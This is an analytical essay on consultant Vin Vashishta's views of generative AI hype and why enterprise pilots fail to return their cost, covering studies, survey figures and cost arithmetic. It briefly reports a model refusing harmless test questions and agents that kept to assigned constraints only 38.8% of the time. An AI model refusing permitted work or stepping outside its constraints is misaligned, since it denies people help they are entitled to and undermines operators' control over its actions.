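# Vin Vashishta on generative AI hype and enterprise return on investment

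## Who Vin Vashishta is and what he says about AI hype

Vin Vashishta is an AI strategy consultant. He founded the consulting firm V Squared in 2012, set out his method in the book *From Data To Profit* (2023), and writes a newsletter called High ROI AI. He focuses on the gap between what companies spend on AI and what they get back. That gap became pressing for many more companies after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and businesses began to buy generative AI, models that produce text, code, images or other content on request. Vashishta thinks the technology is useful but that most companies adopt it badly. He argues that they choose the technology first and then look for a use for it, when they should start with a business problem and find the cheapest technology that solves it.

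### His career and what he sells

Vashishta began his career in 1996, working on databases, building websites and installing PCs, according to his author biography in *From Data To Profit*. He saw one employer go from industry leader to insolvency in two years, and he was laid off twice. He started V Squared after the second layoff, in 2012. In November 2023 he told Supply Chain Now, a broadcaster for the logistics trade, that he had gone to college in the 1990s expecting to build AI for Microsoft. The AI boom of that decade then collapsed, and he spent about 15 years on ordinary software. When he returned to AI, he was asking executives for large sums, and he found that projects without results to show each quarter soon lost their budgets.

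His public following grew on LinkedIn, which has twice named him a Top Voice. His biography also lists him as an ambassador for Gartner, the research and advisory firm. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists 721 issues of *High ROI AI* over five years and "hundreds" of paid subscribers.

Vashishta earns his living by consulting and by selling courses and certifications in AI strategy, AI product management, "opportunity discovery" and making money from AI agents. Supply Chain Now's host, Scott Luton, introduced him in about 2024 as having helped companies generate $3.7 billion with data and AI, and in about mid-2026 put the figure at over $4 billion. Vashishta replied that his firm keeps "a ticker" and hoped to reach $4.5 billion soon. He did not break the total down by client on either occasion, so it is a marketing figure and little evidence of whether his methods work.

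### Some business terms

A *pilot* is a limited trial of a system before a company commits to using it in normal operations. *Production* is routine use by real users, with support, monitoring and consequences for errors. A system can do well in a pilot and still fail in production because paying customers are less forgiving of mistakes than a few willing testers.

*Return on investment*, or ROI, is the gain from a project minus its cost, divided by its cost. A project that costs $100,000 and brings in $150,000 has an ROI of 50%. Vashishta uses *monetization* to mean turning data or AI into measurable revenue or cost savings. A tool that employees enjoy but that has no measurable effect on revenue or costs does not meet his definition.

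### From data science to agents

Vashishta held this position before ChatGPT came out. O'Neill (2022) interviewed him for the podcast *Experiencing Data* on 20 September, about ten weeks before the release. He asked why a company should build data science when it could do analytics, or do either when it could write traditional software. Traditional software follows rules that a programmer has written. Analytics summarizes what has happened, and data science builds statistical models to predict what will happen. He said a company has to justify each step up because "each one of these is more expensive than the last" and less certain to work. Generative AI and agents are further steps up, and he applies the same test to them in much of his later commentary.

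A year after ChatGPT's release, Vashishta said on Supply Chain Now that the most common misunderstanding he met in industry was that a company can "go straight to" AI, whatever its starting point. He said a company first needs data in a usable format and should get some value from each stage along the way. He expected AI to take over parts of everyone's job, including chief executives' jobs, starting with repetitive work that needs little judgement.

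By April 2024 he was talking about hype directly, on an episode of Supply Chain Now about "AI washing", the practice of selling a product as AI when it contains little or none. The episode covered a Logitech mouse with a button that opened ChatGPT, and Vashishta pointed out that Windows users could already open an AI assistant from the corner of the screen. He worried more about Devin, which its makers presented as an AI software engineer. A demonstration video had appeared to show Devin completing paid web-development jobs, but a researcher who looked into it found that it had not really done so. Vashishta feared that executives would see such a video and lay off developers. He said the damage would surface six months or a year later, when projects struggled in production and customers started to complain.

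He distinguished there between a system that functions and one that functions reliably, a distinction he still relies on. He told Supply Chain Now that a model can always produce an answer and still be wrong, and he advised buyers to ignore a vendor's accuracy scores and ask how the product had improved the measures they are responsible for. He said hype persists because a 12% improvement in one part of a business can be a very big deal but gets no attention on social media, where people have to promise tenfold or hundredfold gains.

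His own headlines show that pressure too. In mid-2026 he published a post called "How To Cut Your Token Budget By 80% In 3 Steps". A token is a short word or part of a word, and vendors measure and bill the use of a model in tokens. He opens the post by joking that he feels like he is selling car insurance, then says he has given the same 90-minute consultation at least three times a week for months.

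As the title shows, he had by then moved on to talking mostly about AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, using software tools, with limited supervision. In an interview with Supply Chain Now from about the same time, he described companies that take an existing workflow, swap the old technology for an agent and then wonder where the return is. "Well, there isn't any," he said, because the agent adds too little value to a process that nobody has redesigned. Luton read out survey figures from *McKinsey Quarterly* showing that only 5% of companies were under their AI budget and 54% had overrun it by more than 10%. Vashishta thought this was the wrong thing to measure, because a company can't know whether it should have spent more or less until it has estimated what the spending will bring in.

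Agents make that estimate harder because they cost money every time they run, in a way that ordinary software mostly does not. Suppose an agent costs F to build, and each of n tasks brings in v and costs c to run. Then:

ROI = (n·v − F − n·c) / (F + n·c)

As a made-up example, suppose the agent costs $100,000 to build, and each task is worth $2 and costs 50 cents to run. The ROI is 33% after 100,000 tasks and 233% after a million. But if each task costs $2.50 to run, more use only increases the loss, by 50 cents per task. This is the reason for Vashishta's rule that the recurring cost must stay far below the return on each task. He calls the subject "tokenomics".

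Vashishta's 2023 advice is in some tension with his 2026 advice. In 2023 he recommended small steps, and putting an agent into an unchanged process is about as small a step as a company can take. He seems to mean that a company should redesign one workflow at a time, which would be consistent with both.

### The Gartner hype cycle

Vashishta takes the idea of hype cycles from a chart that Gartner has published since the 1990s. The chart plots expectations of a technology over time, in five stages. Expectations start to rise after a breakthrough (the "innovation trigger"), and publicity drives them to a "peak of inflated expectations". Disappointing results then lower them into a "trough of disillusionment". They recover along a "slope of enlightenment" as users learn what the technology is good for, and level off at a "plateau of productivity". Gartner's analysts place each technology on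 the curve by judgement, so its position reflects their informed opinion of how people feel about it and how mature it is, and does not measure anyone's return on investment.

Goldman (2024), a technology reporter, recalled in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* that the term "generative AI" had appeared in a Gartner hype cycle report in 2020, two years before it began to fill her inbox. When she wrote this in August 2024, the mood had started to turn. That December, BigDATAwire's *Beyond the Buzz* (2024) reported that Gartner had declared generative AI to be in the trough of its hype cycle, as companies struggled to find a return.

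That verdict is now two years old, and the models have improved greatly since. But companies struggled to get value from them across the whole business for longer than the chart's smooth curve might suggest. In February 2026, *Why CFOs need to get out of the office* (Yokoi, 2026) described 2024 as the year of experiments and 2025 as the year meant to bring scale, and found that executives widely felt value was still hard to extract.

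### Believers, sceptics and Vashishta

Some executives would say that this difficulty comes from moving too slowly. *The revolution will be ticketed*, by benn, collects announcements from three companies that were reorganizing around AI. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, wanted to become "lean, fast, and AI-native". Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, was rethinking "every internal process, team, and role", and the payments company Block planned to replace managers whose main job had been to pass information along. A serious argument for these changes is that companies have layers of management partly because people used to have to relay information. If software can now do that, a firm that adds AI to its old structure keeps paying for the layers and gets little of the benefit.

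Vendors take the argument further. Amjad Masad, chief executive of the AI software-building company Replit, told Platformer that within three years people would use fewer apps and more agents. He was also "100 percent sure" that companies would shrink and lay people off, though he expected more companies and more jobs overall. Masad has an obvious interest in agents, but he admitted that a decline in app use might undermine his business.

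Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is the best-known sceptic. He argues that a large language model learns which words tend to follow which, but has no dependable internal model of the facts those words describe. It will therefore sometimes state falsehoods fluently, a fault known as hallucination, and he does not expect more data and computing power alone to remove it. He would combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. Progress since 2022 has weakened the pessimistic forecasts that people drew from this argument, but its point about reliability has held up better. A business has to plan for a system's failures, which are hard to predict from a model's best performance.

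One company's experience suggests that a business can buy some of that reliability. Fortune (2025) described Toqan, an AI assistant at the technology investor Prosus, in which a model checks the overall result for errors and the whole process repeats if the model finds any. This brought hallucinations down to 1.5%. It also multiplied the tokens used per query by 2.5, but the price per token had slightly more than halved, so the system cost only about 10% more to run than in early 2023. Marcus could fairly answer that 1.5% is still too high for some jobs, but it is low enough for many others.

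Vashishta agrees with sceptics that language models hallucinate, but he does not think this makes them worthless. He told Supply Chain Now in 2024 that hallucinations are "an inevitable component" of language models, and that simpler models have their own version of the problem. In an undated episode of Supply Chain Now, apparently from 2024, he said that the hype promised things generative AI would not be able to do for one to three years, but that this did not make it a bubble. He said companies should use it for what it could already do, such as summarizing documents, drafting templates and giving people an easier way to operate other software.

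Vashishta agrees with believers in AI more than his complaints about hype suggest. By 2026 he too was saying that agents produce a return only when a company changes how it works, and he approved of boards that pressed for faster growth over cost-cutting. But the believers reorganize because AI is coming, while he first wants an estimate of its value in each workflow. He has little patience with strategists who call a client a dinosaur for asking what the return will be.

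The weakness of his position is that it is hard to disprove. He can credit any successful AI project to useful technology and blame any failure on bad management. It is also the position that best suits a consultant, since companies have little reason to hire a strategist for technology that is worthless or that works by itself. A fair test would compare companies that follow advice like his with similar companies that don't. If projects failed about as often in both groups, the cause would be something other than management. His accounts of successful clients can't settle this because they don't include that comparison.

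### His record as a forecaster

Some of his predictions are specific enough to check, and one failed quickly. On 20 November 2023, three days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Vashishta told Supply Chain Now that much of the company's talent would follow Altman to Microsoft. Altman returned to OpenAI within days, and the predicted departures to Microsoft did not happen.

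His forecast for agents was more accurate. In the Supply Chain Now episode from about 2024, he compared using agents to giving a five-year-old a job without quite trusting the result, and he expected "intern level" agents in the next couple of years. In the 2026 interview with Supply Chain Now, Luton quoted research that Vashishta had shared on LinkedIn, in which agents completed 99.2% of their assigned tasks but kept to their constraints only 38.8% of the time. An intern with that record would finish nearly everything but need close supervision. Vashishta proposes what he calls an "intent contract", which checks whether the agent followed the prescribed steps, used only the permitted tools and recorded the information behind its decisions.

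## Why generative AI pilots stall before production

Vashishta traces most stalled pilots to decisions that managers make, or fail to make, before anyone writes code. In May 2024 he described the usual sequence on *DataFramed*, a podcast about data science. Leaders demand generative AI at once, but nobody estimates what it will return or translates the business opportunity into something a technical team can build. The team builds a tool anyway, but staff have little reason to use it because the company does not reward them for changing how they work. At the next budget review the project has no financial result to show and loses its funding.

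Even a useful tool can fail to produce a financial return. Suppose an insurer gives 200 claims handlers an assistant that saves each of them 20 minutes a day, or about 67 hours a day in total. If the insurer keeps the same staff and targets, the handlers absorb that time into their day, and the only change in the accounts is the licence fee. To get a return it could measure, the insurer needed to decide at the start to process more claims or hire fewer people, and to record how long claims took before it introduced the assistant.

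*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem at a large pharmaceutical company, where a procurement executive could not see how to justify a tool that made the team faster without directly raising revenue or cutting a measurable cost. The tool might get equipment to scientists sooner, but that was several steps away from profit. Vashishta would want an estimate of the return before the purchase. The example also shows a weakness in his approach, because a company that funds only what it can measure will turn down some worthwhile tools.

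### The first mile and the last mile

In logistics, the "last mile" is the final stretch from a depot to the customer's door, and it is often the most expensive. Vashishta uses the term for getting a working model to the people who should be using it. He calls the start of a project the "first mile", when someone has to find out what the business needs and turn it into a design that engineers can build.

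Vashishta was already discussing the last mile in his 2022 interview with O'Neill. He said that when a company's business strategy and technology strategy diverge, "technology goes in one direction" and customers' needs are left out. He proposed finding people who understand the technology but "have also lived with the users", and training them for strategy roles.

On *DataFramed* he added that companies have mostly collected data for human analysts, and that it lacks the context a model needs. Suppose a sales table shows one shop's revenue falling to zero for three weeks in March. An analyst remembers that the shop closed for repairs, but a model that has only the table may report a collapse in demand, and someone may cut the shop's stock in response. Nobody wrote the reason down because everyone who used the table already knew it, so a better model might flag the three weeks as odd but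 could not recover the reason.

### Why a good demo proves little

A demo leaves out most of what makes production hard. The presenter chooses the inputs, so a customer-service assistant can answer ten prepared questions about refunds perfectly. Real customers misspell product names, ask two things at once and refer to orders stored in another database. The demo doesn't need access to that database, or permission to issue a payment. If the assistant gets an answer wrong in a demo, the presenter runs it again, but in production the company might have to honour a refund it wrongly promised.

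Buyers have become skeptical of generative AI demos. One chief information officer told Challapally and colleagues that perhaps one or two of the dozens of demos the company had seen that year were useful. Others said nobody would use a tool that didn't connect to the software they already had.

A more formal test can mislead in the same way. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a medical example. Epic, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool was a predictive model, not a generative one, so the gap between test results and performance in use existed before ChatGPT.

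### How small errors add up

The main alternative to Vashishta's explanation is that the models are too unreliable for the work, however well a company manages them. Simple arithmetic gives this some support. A system that completes each step of a job correctly with probability p completes all n steps correctly with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, it would complete a ten-step job correctly about 60% of the time. To reach 90%, it would need to get each step right about 99% of the time.

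This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody catches them. If a checker catches four out of five errors and the system then retries the step once, each step succeeds 98.8% of the time and the ten-step job about 89% of the time. The Toqan assistant at Prosus uses a similar check, which requires extra tokens. So a company can get a usable process out of an imperfect model, but somebody has to design the check and include its cost when estimating the return.

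In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how inconsistent even the newest models are. They wrote 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. The team ran every question six times on each of 18 models and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four versions in a family correctly on four tries each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row.

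The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. When all 16 answers had to be right, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Small differences between models also grew. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the 16-answer test, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions. A buyer who compared only the single-try scores would have missed most of that difference.

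The top models still passed the 16-answer test more often than they would have if their errors had fallen at random, because the errors clustered on particular questions. With random errors, a model that was right 97% of the time would pass only about 61% of the time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the other half from questions it got right on only some runs. A company can find the consistent errors by testing before launch and send those cases to a person. The intermittent errors are more dangerous for a pilot because the system may handle a case correctly during the trial and fail on the same case a month later.

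*Humanity's First Exam* is a harsh test of ordinary office work because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, which matters more to an insurer assessing photographs of damaged cars than to a team drafting emails. On the other hand, they tested models on single questions without tools. An agent that makes one of these mistakes early in a long job can carry it through every later step.

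People make mistakes on these questions too. Volunteers working alone and without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is worse than the best models, though Kelly and colleagues did not test the volunteers for consistency. Companies already use approvals and second signatures to catch workers' errors, but models tend to make different ones. In the larger set of candidate questions, people did best on images and worst on arithmetic and rule-following, and the models showed the reverse order. A company that puts a model into an old process may therefore have its checks in the wrong places. That is partly a technical problem and partly the failure to redesign work that Vashishta complains about.

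### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

In August 2025 Fortune published Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), a short article with the headline claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Technology shares fell that week. In *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, Kahn (2025) thought that nervous investors were looking for a reason to sell and had read only the headlines.

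The headline came from *The GenAI Divide*, a study by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab. Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. Estrada and Kahn both reported 150 interviews and 350 employees surveyed, which do not match the figures in the study. People at conferences are not a random sample of managers, and most of the results are based on what interviewees said about their own companies.

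Challapally and colleagues presented the 95% figure in two forms. In their summary, they wrote that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. Later, they reported that 60% of organizations had evaluated task-specific AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. Zava (2026), in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*, tried to trace the popular version of the claim and concluded that nobody can reconstruct it from the study.

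The podcaster Robert Wiblin makes the most damaging objection, which is that the headline 5% success rate counts organizations that never ran a pilot as failures. If 20% of organizations ran a pilot and 5% succeeded, then one in four of those that tried succeeded, which is still disappointing. General-purpose tools such as ChatGPT did much better, with 50% of organizations piloting one and 40% implementing it.

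The study also describes the same 5% of task-specific tools both as successfully implemented and as having reached production, though these are different standards. It counted a tool as successfully implemented only if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or on profit and loss. A tool in daily use that brings a modest benefit has reached production but doesn't meet that definition. A tool that raises productivity without changing profit can meet it, but Vashishta wouldn't count the result as monetization.

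Timing may also have lowered the figure. According to Zava, the study measured outcomes about six months after the pilot. But Challapally and colleagues found that large companies took nine months or longer to go from pilot to full implementation, while the fastest mid-sized firms took about 90 days. A six-month cut-off would miss some large companies' projects that succeeded later.

In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), Futuriom called the data messy and asked whether the study was a marketing project. There is some reason to ask, since NANDA develops protocols that let AI agents find and work with one another, and the study lists NANDA among the frameworks it says will help companies succeed. Kahn also noticed this incentive but saw no sign that the team had skewed its results.

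### The learning gap

Challapally and colleagues blamed the failures on what they called a "learning gap". Most of the tools they looked at did not retain feedback, adapt to a company's way of working or improve with use. One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, but she kept going back to ChatGPT, which costs about $20 a month. She said its answers were better, even though the vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology. But she would not use ChatGPT for important contracts, because it did not retain her clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes.

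Kahn described the learning gap differently, saying that people and organizations did not understand how to use the tools. That reading fits Vashishta's view, but it explains only part of the problem. A tool that cannot remember a correction has a technical defect, even if its model is excellent. Users and executives rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the biggest obstacle to wider use, followed by concerns about output quality.

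The study describes the products of early 2025, when ChatGPT's memory feature was still in testing. If missing memory was the main cause of failure, companies using newer tools with better memory should succeed more often. If they don't, management is the more likely explanation.

Challapally and colleagues also reported that tools bought from or developed with an outside vendor reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools that companies built themselves. This finding has shaped many companies' choice between buying and building. But if only a quarter of pilots succeeded overall, the success rates for buying and building can't both be higher than that, so "deployment" must have a looser meaning here or refer to a different group of projects.

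It is also unclear what the percentages measure. A table in the study gives almost the same figures, 66% and 33%, as shares of all deployments. If two thirds of the tools in use came from vendors, a buyer still could not work out how often vendors' tools fail without knowing how many projects companies started, and the team admits that it lacked precise data on this. It also warns that companies that buy may differ in skill or willingness to take risks from those that build. The finding is a reasonable basis for asking a vendor for a price before hiring engineers, but it supports little beyond that.

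### Gartner's count of abandoned projects

Gartner, the research firm behind the hype cycle, gives a less dramatic figure. Its undated guide for executives, *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail*, reports that companies abandoned at least half of their generative AI projects after proof of concept, an early trial of whether an idea can work. The guide attributes this to poor data quality, weak risk controls, rising costs and unclear business value, and identifies organizations' approach to the work, rather than the technology, as the biggest obstacle.

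Gartner's analysts share much of Vashishta's diagnosis. They put poor choice of use case and lack of business value at the top of their list, and they also describe staff who stop using a tool because nobody prepared them for it. They share his concern about running costs, and report that companies abruptly cancel projects that work well because nobody budgeted for thousands of users.

Gartner says it analysed hundreds of projects but does not explain in the guide how it chose them or decided why each one failed. Like Vashishta, it sells advice on avoiding these mistakes. Abandoning a project is not always a bad outcome, because a proof of concept is meant to test cheaply whether an idea works. A company that tries ten ideas for $20,000 each and drops eight has spent $160,000 on the failures, but it may still do much better than a company that puts $2 million into its only idea and refuses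 to drop it.

Other counts vary widely. Kahn cites a 2023 finding from the consulting firm Capgemini that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and a 2025 S&P Global finding that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. These figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't establish whether the failure rate has fallen. In both, though, a large share of projects stopped early.

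### Organization or technology

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer support for both sides of this argument. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organizational change will limit how quickly AI affects society more than capability will. That is close to Vashishta's view on a larger scale. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

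Their essay announces a new research organization and sets out its worldview. It doesn't study why pilots fail, but the distinction between verifiable and open-ended work is useful for companies. A coding agent can run tests to find out whether its program works, but no comparable test exists for a negotiating strategy, and a person may need almost as long to check the draft as to write one. A company can redesign the process around such a task and still save very little.

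In *The GenAI Divide*, tools for summarizing calls, handling contracts and forms, and writing repetitive code tended to succeed, while tools that had to follow complex internal logic tended to stall. For quick tasks such as emails and summaries, 70% of respondents preferred AI to a junior colleague, but for projects lasting several weeks, 90% preferred the human.

Management therefore probably explains most failures on short tasks that a person can review quickly. The models have been good enough for many of these tasks since at least 2025. Employees showed this by using ChatGPT at work whether or not their employers had bought it. Reliability matters much more for long tasks with little supervision. Kahn, who mostly blames companies' choices, accepts that a 5% difference in reasoning ability or hallucination rates can substantially change a business project's outcome.

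Vashishta's sequence still describes the way many projects lose money, but he is less convincing when he treats management as the main cause everywhere. Some of what looks like bad management comes from constraints that managers did not choose. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, has suggested that companies should stop making models follow existing procedures and let them find their own route to a result. He attributes many of those procedures to bureaucracy and office politics. Kahn replies that many procedures in large companies exist because regulators require them. If regulators require a slow approval step, a bank can't remove it to make an agent pay off, however well it planned the pilot.

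## Where generative AI pays for itself

Vashishta sees two main ways for a company to make money from generative AI. It can buy tools that save its staff time, or it can sell something new built on data that only it has. He ranks new revenue from a company's own data highest. Bought tools are easier to assess, though, because their prices are public.

### What a bought tool has to save

Vashishta advised companies to own only the technology that is core to their business. His example of a bought tool in 2024 was Microsoft Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Outlook and other office programs that cost $30 per person per month. An insurer's method for pricing risk would be core, because it affects which customers the insurer wins and how much it loses on them. A tool for summarizing meetings would not be core, and Microsoft can spread the cost of building one over far more users than any insurer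 has. The MIT team's finding that bought tools reached deployment more often than built ones weakly supports his advice.

If a company buys 1,000 Copilot licences for $360,000 a year and an employee's time costs $60 an hour, each user has to save half an hour a month, or about a minute and a half per working day, to cover the fee. Time spent learning the tool adds to the cost. If each person spends two hours on it, the first-year cost rises to $480,000 and the break-even point to 40 minutes a month. If only 400 of the 1,000 people then use the tool, each of them has to save 100 minutes a month.

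That is still only about five minutes a day. A company that built its own assistant with three engineers at $200,000 each would spend $600,000 a year before paying for a model. Licences for 10,000 users would cost $3.6 million, so building might be cheaper at that scale. The choice therefore depends on a company's size as well as on what is core to its business.

Early users thought Copilot easily met this standard. In a survey for Microsoft's *Empowering employees with generative AI at their fingertips* (2024), 70% said they were more productive and 71% said they saved time on administrative tasks. But Microsoft was surveying customers about its own product, and people can feel more productive without finishing more work.

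### Where the saved time goes

Vashishta has also said that a productivity gain already counts as making money, which seems inconsistent with his own definition of monetization. As with the insurer's claims handlers, the half hour is worth $30 to the company only if it leads to more output that somebody pays for or to a smaller wage bill. Otherwise, the $360,000 makes the working day easier but brings the company no financial return.

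Making work easier can have some financial value by reducing resignations. If replacing an employee costs $30,000, preventing 12 resignations a year pays for the licences. *The Copilot Conundrum* (2024), by the IT services firm Insight, argued that Copilot's main benefit at the time was to employees' experience of work. In Insight's work with clients, measurable gains from Copilot were "the unicorn — not the usual — use cases".

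The best evidence on this question comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) used two surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, that covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI chatbots. They linked the answers to official employment records, so they did not have to rely on self-reported pay and hours.

Humlum and Vestergaard used a method called difference-in-differences. If chatbot users' pay rose by 5% and similar non-users' pay rose by 4%, they would attribute the extra percentage point to chatbots. This works only if the two groups' pay would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which is doubtful when ambitious people are quicker to try new tools. They therefore also compared workers whose employers had different chatbot policies, since workers have less control over those.

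The time savings averaged 3%. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and their estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. TechRadar's headline, *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time*, overstated the result, since the article itself gives a time saving of 2.8%. The article also reported that chatbots created new tasks for 8.4% of workers, which added to their workloads.

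Even a 3% saving comes to 4.8 hours in a 160-hour month, worth $288 at $60 an hour, or almost ten times Copilot's licence fee. To cover the fee, a company therefore needs to turn only about a tenth of the saved time into extra output or lower costs. The Danish records suggest that employers were not cutting costs by paying for fewer hours. They may have received more or better work for the same wages, but records of pay and hours can't show whether they did.

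A follow-up study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), found much the same for pay and hours, this time ruling out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. The updated abstract of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* adds that the result held even for heavy users, workers who reported large gains and workplaces that had invested substantially. This weakens the argument that the average hides a group of successful firms, though the result doesn't cover those firms' profits.

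Employers did change how people worked. Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers had new tasks producing content, overseeing AI and connecting it to other systems. Some chatbot users also moved into better-paid occupations where the tools were more useful, but too few did to raise average earnings. Humlum told RFBerlin, the research institute that published the follow-up, that anyone watching only employment and wage totals would miss this change.

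### Profits and a successful rewrite

The Danish results describe the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, is more recent and covers profit directly. In its survey, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, compared with 39% in 2025. "Any effect" is a low standard, and the figures are based on managers' own estimates.

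If weak models had been the main obstacle, the share should have risen as the models improved. It didn't, which gives Vashishta's explanation some support. But the share could stay flat even while companies gained more, because a company whose gain grew from 1% of profit to 10% would count once in each survey. A company that started redesigning its work in 2025 also may not have finished.

Software has produced much clearer savings. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex newsletter, November 2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt the software behind its own Copilot, a coding agent separate from Microsoft's office assistant. GitHub produced the new version, more than 800,000 lines of Rust code, in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work with AI agents. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have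 taken a whole team a year or two.

If the older method had needed five engineers for 18 months, at $200,000 a year each, it would have cost $1.5 million. If the AI method used the equivalent of three engineers for three and a half months, their time cost $175,000, and the total with the AI bill was $295,000. The ROI is about 400% if the avoided cost counts as the gain. If the engineer's estimate was double the true figure, the older method would still have cost $750,000.

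This calculation assumes that GitHub would have paid for the rewrite anyway. If it would otherwise have kept the old software, the gain is only the value of the new version's speed, reliability or easier maintenance. GitHub also sells coding agents, so it has a reason to publicize a success. Even so, it turned the saved time into a finished product that would otherwise have required a lot of paid labour, which many offices don't seem to do.

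Rewriting a program is unusually well suited to agents because the old version shows what the new one should do. Engineers can run the same input through both and compare the results. Most office work is harder to check, so it would be a mistake to expect a 400% return from an agent that writes market analyses.

### Revenue from a company's own data

A bought tool is also limited because competitors can buy it. If every insurer in a market processes claims 10% more cheaply, competition may force them to pass much of the saving on to customers. Data that only one company holds is harder to copy, which is the best economic reason for Vashishta's ranking.

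Vashishta used the grocery delivery company Instacart as an example. Instacart can see what shoppers search for and what they buy. A cereal brand will pay to appear near the top when someone searches for breakfast food, and Instacart can check whether that person then bought the cereal. Instacart would have the order data anyway, so advertising gives it a second way to make money from it.

Instacart is a better example of the value of data than of generative AI. It was selling advertising before ChatGPT existed, and choosing which advert to show is mainly a prediction problem. It also already had many shoppers whom brands wanted to reach. A maker of industrial pumps may have excellent records of when its pumps break down, but it has no comparable audience to sell to advertisers. It might sell a maintenance service instead, but it would have to design, price and support that service.

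Vashishta's 2023 book has two chapters on large models, one on "Quick Wins" and one on "The Bigger Picture". The headings in the second chapter include the costs of large models, the growing importance of mapping workflows, and how Microsoft "successfully monetized" its $10 billion investment. It was early to declare success, since the book came out about six months after Microsoft announced its 2023 investment in OpenAI.

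By June 2026 he was more specific about what a software company should own. *What Google Did To Websites Is Happening To Your App Right Now* (2026) divides an application into the interface people see, the logic that runs the workflow, and the data underneath. He expects agents built into Windows, WhatsApp, WeChat and Apple's Siri to take over the interface. A user would ask for a result, and the agent would use whichever app could supply it.

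Vashishta argues that this will make many apps interchangeable. An app has to open its functions to agents to stay reachable, but it then loses the screens and habits that kept customers from switching. He expects value to remain in difficult calculations, such as those in a pricing engine or risk model, and in the database a company treats as authoritative. He thinks this database will matter more because agents struggle when six systems hold different records for the same customer, a problem employees used to resolve by hand.

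He supports the forecast with what happened to websites after Google began to answer questions on its own results page. He cites a Pew Research Center finding that about 8% of users clicked an ordinary result when an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% when it did not. But the example also weakens his case for data. As he says, websites' content became more valuable, yet much of the money went to the company whose interface displayed it. Owning good data is therefore not enough without a way to charge for access or withhold it.

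The argument also creates a problem for his Instacart example. Instacart can sell adverts because people look at its screens while they shop. If an agent places the order, the cereal brand has nobody to show an advert to, although it might pay to influence the agent's choice. Vashishta ends the article by advertising his product management course, and he has an interest in making software companies feel they need a new strategy.

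### Cutting the token bill

The Copilot calculation is simple because a licence has a fixed price. Most agents cost more as they do more work, and by mid-2026 many companies had stopped treating heavy use as a sign of success. According to Fortune (2026), executives were now asking in nearly every review how to get results while controlling AI costs. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, reported that Uber's engineers had used up the company's 2026 AI budget in four months, after which Uber capped each engineer's AI spending at $1,500 a month.

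A long conversation costs more than its length suggests because the model normally receives the whole history again at every turn. Stevens Institute of Technology gives an example in which each turn adds 100 new input tokens and 100 output tokens. The second turn sends 300 tokens to the model, and the third sends 500. Over n turns, the total input is:

100 + 300 + 500 + … = 100n²

Ten turns use 10,000 input tokens, although only 1,000 are new. Fifty turns use 250,000. An agent that keeps reviewing and retrying its own work can run up a large bill this way, and Stevens puts the cost of an unconstrained agent at $5 to $8 per software engineering task.

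Vashishta opens his post on token budgets, listed by Reletter, by promising to save companies 80% to 90% with three changes to their AI strategy, which the opening does not name. Savings of that size are plausible for a company with a wasteful setup, and one technical measure can be enough to achieve them. With *prompt caching*, vendors store the model's processing of text it has already received and charge less to reuse it. In a set of slides, UT Austin priced one run with Anthropic's Claude at $22.97 with caching and $130.68 without it, a reduction of 82.4%.

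That was a recalculation of one run's bill, and a company that already uses caching has already made that saving. The stored text also expires, after five minutes by default with Anthropic, so the company may have to pay full price again if an agent waits for a manager's approval. Vashishta's three changes may be quite different. For example, he could recommend ordinary software for routine steps, as he did before ChatGPT.

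A large cost reduction can make a useful agent profitable. For the agent whose tasks each bring in $2 and cost $2.50 to run, an 80% cut turns a loss of 50 cents per task into a gain of $1.50. A task that brings in nothing still has an ROI of −100% after the cut, because all the money spent on it is lost.

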